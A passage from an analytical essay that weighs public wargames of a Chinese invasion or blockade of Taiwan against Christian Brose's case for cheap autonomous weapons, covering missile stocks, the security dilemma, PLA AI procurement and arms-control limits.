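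The United States could do much of this without the bases and carriers that China had hit. Its submarines entered the Taiwan Strait, where a squadron of four sank about eight amphibious ships and eight escorts or decoys every three and a half days. The United States lost about a fifth of the submarines in each such period. Bombers flew from places such as Hawaii and Alaska, which few Chinese weapons could reach. Twelve bombers could fire about 200 standoff missiles, which aircraft can launch from beyond the reach of most enemy defences.

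Anti-access weapons therefore also work against an invader. Brose recognises this and wants the United States to "create the same dilemmas for our competitors". But in this game the United States already did this, largely with crewed submarines and bombers.

China also faced a hard choice about when to attack the bases, because striking at once, as it does in Brose's scenario, could bring Japan into the war. Twenty-five experts spent two days at Syracuse University in August 2025 planning an invasion of Taiwan from China's side. According to War on the Rocks' *A Wargame to Take Taiwan, from China's Perspective* (2025), the exercise cast doubt on the American assumption that China would open with a huge landing and strikes on US bases.

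Chinese players in the CSIS game often hesitated too. The United States used the delay to pack more aircraft onto Japanese airfields, and China then destroyed hundreds of them. The Chinese teams that never attacked Japan did worse than those that did. The game supports Brose's view of how much China would gain by striking, though he may be wrong about when it would strike.

### Why the secret games may differ

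These results are much better for the United States than those Brose and other insiders describe. Cancian and colleagues offer what they call "informed guesses" about why the results differ.

US losses in wargames may overstate China's chances in a real war. Pentagon modellers build their results up from excellent data on individual weapons. This works well for missile attacks, but it can make an invasion look too easy because it leaves out much of the confusion of landing an army on a hostile shore. Planners may also overrate the enemy. Before the 1991 Gulf War, models predicted American casualties several orders of magnitude higher than the real ones. And some games, like Hyten's, are meant to expose weaknesses.

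Another suggestion is that many games cover only the first few days, when the United States is weakest. This fits badly with Robert Work's account, in which Blue starts well and then does worse. The point about invasions is more convincing, because RAND's researchers made a similar mistake about Russia's ability to move and supply a large army.

But classified information could also make the outlook worse for the United States. CSIS used none, and the designers concede that it might change their results for cyber and space weapons. In their game, both sides mostly jammed and dazzled each other's satellites. Neither fired missiles at them, because each feared losing its own. In Brose's scenario, China shoots down American satellites. Ellis and Ferguson warn that losing its satellites could cancel all of America's other advantages, so the outcome may depend heavily on whether fear of retaliation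 would restrain China.

### Brose's best reply

Brose could accept the CSIS results and answer that the four conditions are demanding. The United States doesn't control all of them. Its treaty arrangements with Japan call for "consultation" before American forces fly combat missions from Japanese soil. Many Japanese officials take this to mean that Washington needs permission, while American officials tend to think Washington only has to give notice. American voters also may not support entering the war quickly. Ellis and Ferguson cite polling from 2024 in which most Americans were unwilling to send troops to defend Taiwan.

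In every play of CSIS's base case, the United States fired its entire stock of about 450 of its best anti-ship missile within a week, then relied on a more plentiful missile that may not be able to hit ships at sea. The bombers might also be less safe than CSIS assumed. Walton and Shugart argue that China can attack airfields anywhere, including in the continental United States.

The result depends on four assumptions, but it is more robust than that suggests. Many of the pessimistic plays weakened several of them at once, and the usual outcome was a stalemate. China could win outright only if the United States stayed out of the war or lost the use of Japan.

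Brose's stronger reply is that the United States could lose too much even if it won. While the games were still under way, Matthew Cancian, one of their designers, told Breaking Defense (2022) that in many of them the United States would lose "almost its entire global fleet of tactical aviation". The final report's figures were less extreme. The Air Force lost an average of 12 to 32 per cent of its operational fighters and attack aircraft, depending on the scenario, and about 40 per cent in one of the worst plays.

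That is still an enormous loss. Replacing the aircraft would take two to four years at the production rates of the time. Replacing the ships would take decades, because only two American shipyards were building large surface warships. China would probably rebuild faster. Cancian and colleagues warn that the United States could win the battle and suffer more in the long run than the defeated Chinese. If Chinese leaders expected the prospect of such losses to keep Washington out of the war, they might invade. So the vulnerability of the bases is a serious problem even if Brose is wrong that it leads to defeat.

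China would also suffer heavy losses. In the base case it lost nearly all its amphibious fleet and left about 30,000 troops stranded on Taiwan, most of whom would probably have become prisoners. The designers think a failure on that scale could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power.

### A blockade

China could also try to cut off Taiwan's supplies without invading. *Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025) describes a CSIS wargame of this scenario, set in 2028 and played 26 times. In 21 of the plays the designers fixed how far each side could escalate, and in the other five the players decided. The designers measured military losses, the cargo that reached Taiwan, and the effect on its economy, but did not name winners.

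A blockade removes some of the advantages the United States had in the invasion game. China has no army stranded on a beach, and the Americans have to escort slow cargo ships through waters that Chinese missiles can reach. Taiwan's natural gas runs out in about ten days. When Taiwan faced Chinese submarines and mines without American forces, it lost 40 per cent of the ships heading for its ports.

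When the United States joined in, convoys kept Taiwan supplied in most scenarios, often with huge losses. In one play of the game that the designers presented at CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), both sides fought only over the convoys. Taiwan's electricity production fell to 35 per cent of its peacetime level and later recovered, but more than a hundred merchant ships were lost, and each side lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships.

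Two of the five free plays grew into a general war, with American missiles hitting the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan. Unsheltered air bases were again a critical American weakness in the wider wars. But China's losses were often higher than America's, and American submarines and bombers with standoff missiles again did devastating damage.

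## From lost wargames to an AI arms race

Brose wants a different kind of force from the submarines and bombers that did much of the damage in the CSIS games. He made the case in a 2019 Foreign Affairs essay, which Al Majalla reprinted as *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*. He updated the argument with evidence from Ukraine in *Moneyball Military* (2023).

Brose argues that cheap sensors, especially on satellites, are making it very hard for anything large to hide, so American forces should expect to lose a lot of equipment. A military with thousands of cheap machines can replace such losses, unlike one with a few expensive ships and aircraft, and its enemy has to spread missiles over many more targets. Brose writes that the United States wins over time if China needs more time and money to destroy American systems than the United States needs to replace them. He thinks the opposite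 is true today. He told the House Armed Services Committee that it was "a losing game" to buy multibillion-dollar platforms that China can overwhelm with multimillion-dollar weapons.

Brose argues for autonomy first because keeping people alive inside machines is expensive. He also expects the enemy to break communications networks that run through central hubs. A machine that can interpret its own sensor data can keep operating without the hub, and it shortens the kill chain because the data doesn't have to travel to a headquarters and back.

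In the last step of his argument, Brose writes that China and Russia have "fewer ethical concerns", so American hesitation would give them an advantage. He wants machines to have only as much autonomy as is ethically acceptable, but he expects software to become better than "a scared 19-year-old" at telling a tank from another vehicle.

Brose's remedy is more plausible because he aims to deny China dominance rather than restore America's. Cheap missiles can sink an invasion fleet much more easily than they can control the sky over China.

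### The case for cheap weapons

The factors that mattered most in the public games included stocks of anti-ship missiles, access to Japanese bases, and dispersing or sheltering aircraft. None of these needs new AI. But the importance of missile stocks supports the half of Brose's remedy that calls for building more weapons. Brose points to years of wargames in which American forces use up their most decisive weapons within a few weeks.

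The same problem appeared in the 2026 war with Iran. In June, Stassis reported Brose's claim that American forces had fired eight to ten years' production of Tomahawk long-range cruise missiles in a few weeks. Brose said that the government should keep buying such "exquisite weapons" but needed cheaper ones as well. Anduril had just opened a large factory in Ohio to make them, so his argument also promoted the company's products.

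Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues (2026) agree about the shortage in *Out of Ammo*, a Council on Foreign Relations report published in August. They found that the war had severely depleted American stocks of interceptors and precision-guided weapons, which will take years to rebuild. They propose "precise mass", meaning large numbers of cheap, accurate, expendable weapons and sensors, such as drones and low-cost missiles. They call it the most viable way to deter China, because factories can't produce enough submarines, fighters and top-end missiles within two years. They would still buy those weapons, in what they call a "high-low" mix. This position is close to what Brose said in June, and much milder than his 2019 claim that a military of few, large, expensive systems "will not survive on future battlefields".

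But a cheap weapon isn't always good value. The average cost of a hit is the weapon's price divided by its chance of hitting. Brose puts the average price of an American air-launched cruise missile at $1.35 million. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 per cent of these missiles hit and that a $200,000 drone hits 10 per cent of the time.

- **The missile** costs $2.25 million per hit.
- **The drone** costs $2 million per hit, which is slightly better.
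- **The drone against improved defences**, which let only 5 per cent through, costs $4 million per hit.

The sums leave out the drone's smaller warhead, which counts against it, and the interceptors China uses up shooting down drones, which count in its favour.

Distance is another difficulty. Doshi and colleagues cite Ukraine as proof that a country can expand production this much in two years, but warn that the Pacific needs some different weapons. Many of Ukraine's drones fly only a few tens of kilometres. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and Guam is about 2,700 kilometres from Taiwan. A short-range weapon therefore has to be in or near Taiwan before the war, or travel on a ship or aircraft that survives long enough to launch it. Doshi and colleagues note that the United States already has plenty of cheap munitions with this problem. Brose seems to recognise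 the problem, since Hammes reports that the book also calls for stationing more forces in Asia. Those forces would need bases within range of Chinese missiles.

CNAS's *Stuck in the Cul-de-Sac* (2025) offers a more mundane explanation for the shortage, which is that budgets put too much money into long-term development and too little into producing weapons for the near future. If that is right, the Pentagon could do much to ease the shortage by ordering more of the missiles that factories already make.

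### The case for autonomy

The success of cheap weapons is not evidence that autonomous weapons work, since a cheap cruise missile can follow a programmed route without any modern AI. Brose cites an estimate that Ukraine was losing as many as 10,000 drones a month in 2023, but people were steering most of them by remote control. The estimate shows how many drones a war can consume, but it is weak evidence about whether machines can choose targets well.

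Jamming is a better argument for autonomy. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* examines Replicator, a programme the Pentagon launched in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. It reports that drones in Ukraine became less effective from late summer 2024, as both sides got better at jamming them and sending them false GPS signals. Ukrainian forces responded by controlling some drones through wires. Wires are impractical over Pacific distances, so a drone there may have to finish its mission without an operator's control.

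The same researchers thought that fully autonomous weapons for defending Taiwan were at least five years away. They also doubted that American leaders would risk escalation by using them against a blockade, which they consider China's most likely strategy. Their estimate is about two years old, and AI has improved quickly since. But better models don't remove one obstacle they identified, the shortage of real data on how Chinese forces would behave in a large war.

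Stopping an invasion may not require full autonomy. Anti-ship missiles that fly to an area and use their own sensors to find a ship have existed for decades, and large ships crossing a known strait are fairly easy targets for them. It is much harder to build a force in which one person commands many machines that divide up the targets among themselves, and there is little public evidence that it can be done. Brose admits that "no one actually knows" all the uses of these systems, and that the first purchases may help only a little. Yet he also wrote in 2023 that it might be too late if the new approach wasn't delivering at scale within two years.

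His standard, that an autonomous weapon should decide better than people do under the stress of combat, also has a gap. Autonomous weapons could make fewer mistakes than soldiers on average and still be more dangerous, because weapons running the same software are likely to make the same mistakes. A frightened soldier who misidentifies a truck may fire on one truck, but a disguise or an unusual truck that fools one drone could fool a thousand. A better standard would also cover the worst plausible failure and whether a commander could stop it in time.

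### Hammes's and Deptula's objections

T. X. Hammes, a researcher at the National Defense University, objects in his review that the book is almost entirely about the kill chain. He writes that Brose neglects strategy, resources, training and the plans for using weapons, all of which have decided past wars. Russia's failures of training and supply in 2022 support this objection. But Hammes doesn't defend the old platforms. In *An Affordable Defense of Asia* (2020), he calls autonomy "a requirement" and expects mass to return.

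He also objects that Brose has no plan for changing the incentives that lead Congress to protect old weapons, and thinks no solution can work without one. Brose recognised this obstacle in 2019, when he wrote that pilots, contractors and unhappy voters would give members of Congress strong reasons to block change. In the book he proposed redirecting 5 per cent of the military budget. By 2023 he wanted tens of billions of additional dollars, so that the Pentagon wouldn't have to cut other things. Extra money would probably be easier for Congress to accept, but it avoids the choice between old and new weapons.

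David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told the Washington Examiner that "there is no silver bullet solution", but he wanted swarms of uncrewed vehicles to be part of the future force. He is now dean of the Mitchell Institute, which examined a version of this question in the wargame behind its April 2026 report.

One of the game's two American teams had the Air Force that current plans would produce by 2035. According to Exchange Monitor (2026), that team had 28 B-21 stealth bombers and none of the new F-47 fighters. The other team had 85 B-21s and 40 F-47s, which it used to attack airfields and missile sites inside China. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the second team might have stopped the invasion, but that neither team could sustain a long war.

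Gunzinger and Penney (2026) conclude in *Rebuilding American Airpower*, the institute's report on the game, that uncrewed aircraft supplement piloted ones rather than replace them. They still consider drones important because a small Air Force flying long distances has to attack in bursts, and China can recover in between. Drones based closer to Taiwan could keep up the pressure during those gaps.

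The game is a weak test of Brose's remedy, though. The stronger force had more drones as well as more bombers, and the Mitchell Institute says it would need extra money, so the game compared a richer Air Force with a poorer one. A fairer test would have had a third team spend the price of the 57 extra bombers and 40 fighters on cheap drones and missiles. The stronger team's plan also depended on bombing the mainland of a nuclear-armed country, which Brose's more defensive aim may not require.

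Gunzinger and Penney recommend buying at least 300 F-47s, and many more B-21s as well. Defense Daily's *Report Advises Air Force To Rebuild Strategic Attack Capacity* identifies the makers as Boeing and Northrop Grumman. Mitchell Institute's *Our Supporters* lists both companies as donors, but it also lists Anduril, Brose's company, which is therefore helping to fund a think tank that warns against relying too much on drones. The donors' interests don't all favour piloted aircraft, although most would gain from a bigger Air Force budget.

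### The security dilemma

Suppose the United States places thousands of anti-ship drones around Taiwan. It wants to stop an invasion, but Chinese planners see weapons that could sink their fleet and close their ports. They build more drones and missiles, which threaten American bases. The political scientist Robert Jervis called this the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe.

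In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a researcher at CNAS, argues that this describes military AI better than "arms race" does. The definition of an arms race he uses requires abnormally fast growth in military spending, above 10 per cent a year. He cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. That figure is now old, and Doshi and colleagues report that Congress has since provided tens of billions of dollars for precise mass. But the risks Scharre describes don't depend on whether the competition meets the definition.

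Scharre acknowledges that making a rival less secure can deter an attack, and Brose wants Chinese leaders to doubt that an invasion would work. But China's response could leave both countries worse off. The Belfer Center researchers expect Replicator to worsen the security dilemma, and think an arms race in autonomous weapons could favour China because it has more factories and makes drones more cheaply. This is awkward for Brose, who says the United States can't win a traditional shipbuilding race against China. His best answer is probably that the defender doesn't need as many drones as China, because only China has to get an army across the strait.

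There is good evidence that American programmes have spurred Chinese ones. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Elsa Kania, a specialist on China's military, examined China's reaction to the Third Offset, a Pentagon strategy of the mid-2010s that relied on AI, autonomous weapons and teams of people and machines. Chinese military researchers followed the strategy closely, and Kania concluded that it intensified China's efforts. But the Pentagon had adopted it because it feared Chinese and Russian missiles and networks, so each side was reacting to the other.

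China had other reasons to pursue AI. Its government had funded AI research since the late 1980s. Kania writes that the 2016 victory of AlphaGo, Google's program for playing the board game Go, helped persuade Beijing to spend much more. American military restraint might have slowed China's military AI, but very probably would not have stopped it.

### What the PLA is buying

The best recent public evidence comes from *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It draws on more than 9,000 requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, asking companies to bid for AI-related work. The PLA wanted AI to detect American ships and submarines, counter American satellites and advise commanders. In one request, it sought a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over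 more than 200 miles.

Many of the contracts were small, with deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA is trying many ideas quickly. The researchers' report is strong evidence of China's aims but weak evidence of its capabilities, because the requests don't show whether any of the products worked or reached the troops. The researchers also had no access to secret documents and left most robots and autonomous vehicles for a later study.

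CSET's *China’s AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article by the same researchers, discusses China's wider programme. The Decoder's summary, *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, mentions drone swarms, as well as autonomous combat aircraft that China displayed at a parade in September 2025, though the display doesn't prove that the aircraft would work in a war.

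Probasco and colleagues found that the United States still leads in the most advanced AI models, and they urge it to protect its leads in space, undersea warfare and sensing. They warn that having the best AI companies doesn't guarantee that the American military will adopt AI faster than the PLA.

The study partly supports Brose's view that China will delegate more to machines. The PLA wants AI advice partly because it doesn't trust its officers to make good decisions. But Kania found that Chinese military thinkers also worry about machine errors. Even a government with few scruples has a practical reason to avoid weapons that attack the wrong target.

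### Haste and escalation

Scharre's first worry is the speed of fighting. If one side's machines react faster than people can, the other side may feel forced to automate as well, even if the machines make worse decisions. Leaders could then struggle to limit or end a war. Something similar has happened in stock markets, where automated trading made prices crash within minutes. Regulators now halt trading when prices move too fast, but wars have no regulator who can do this.

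He also fears that militaries will rush weapons into service. The V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, shows how this can happen without a foreign competitor. Under pressure to meet its schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000.

*Out of Ammo* shows how strong the pressure is now. Doshi and colleagues urge the Pentagon to put schedule ahead of concerns about cost and quality, and to accept some technical risk. This is reasonable for a cheap missile that sometimes misses, but much more dangerous for a weapon that chooses its own targets, which could attack a neutral ship during a crisis. The case for buying cheap weapons quickly is therefore stronger than the case for fielding autonomous ones quickly.

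Brose replies that the greater danger is moving too slowly, because American restraint would not stop China. The evidence from CSET and Kania mostly supports his claim about China. Most people in American national security probably agree with him, since Scharre told TIME that his concern about accidents was a minority view among them.

But Scharre wants the United States to keep competing while testing its systems properly and encouraging others to do the same. Brose's reply is a good argument against a one-sided halt, which Scharre doesn't propose, but a poor argument against careful testing. Even if China would build these weapons whatever the United States does, it might build them faster and less carefully if it thinks it is losing a race.

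### Limits that Brose could accept

Brose's premises rule out a ban that only the United States would obey, but they allow strict American testing, which he already wants and which does not require China's consent.

He also suggests limits on where autonomous weapons can fight. American policy has used the idea of "areas of active hostilities", limited zones where the threshold for using force is lower. Under such a rule, an autonomous weapon might choose its own targets in the Taiwan Strait during an invasion, but not in a busy shipping lane during a crisis.

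An agreement with China would fit Brose's premises if both sides had to follow it and could detect cheating. Scharre suggests codes of conduct and other measures to build confidence. Probasco and colleagues think that binding agreements are unlikely but that talks could help set minimum technical standards for AI that advises commanders.

Checking compliance would be hard because, as Kania points out, outsiders can't tell how autonomous a drone is by looking at it, and a software update could change that overnight. Rules about behaviour, such as how close uncrewed vessels may come to the other side's ships in peacetime, would be easier to check because each navy could see whether the other was keeping its distance.
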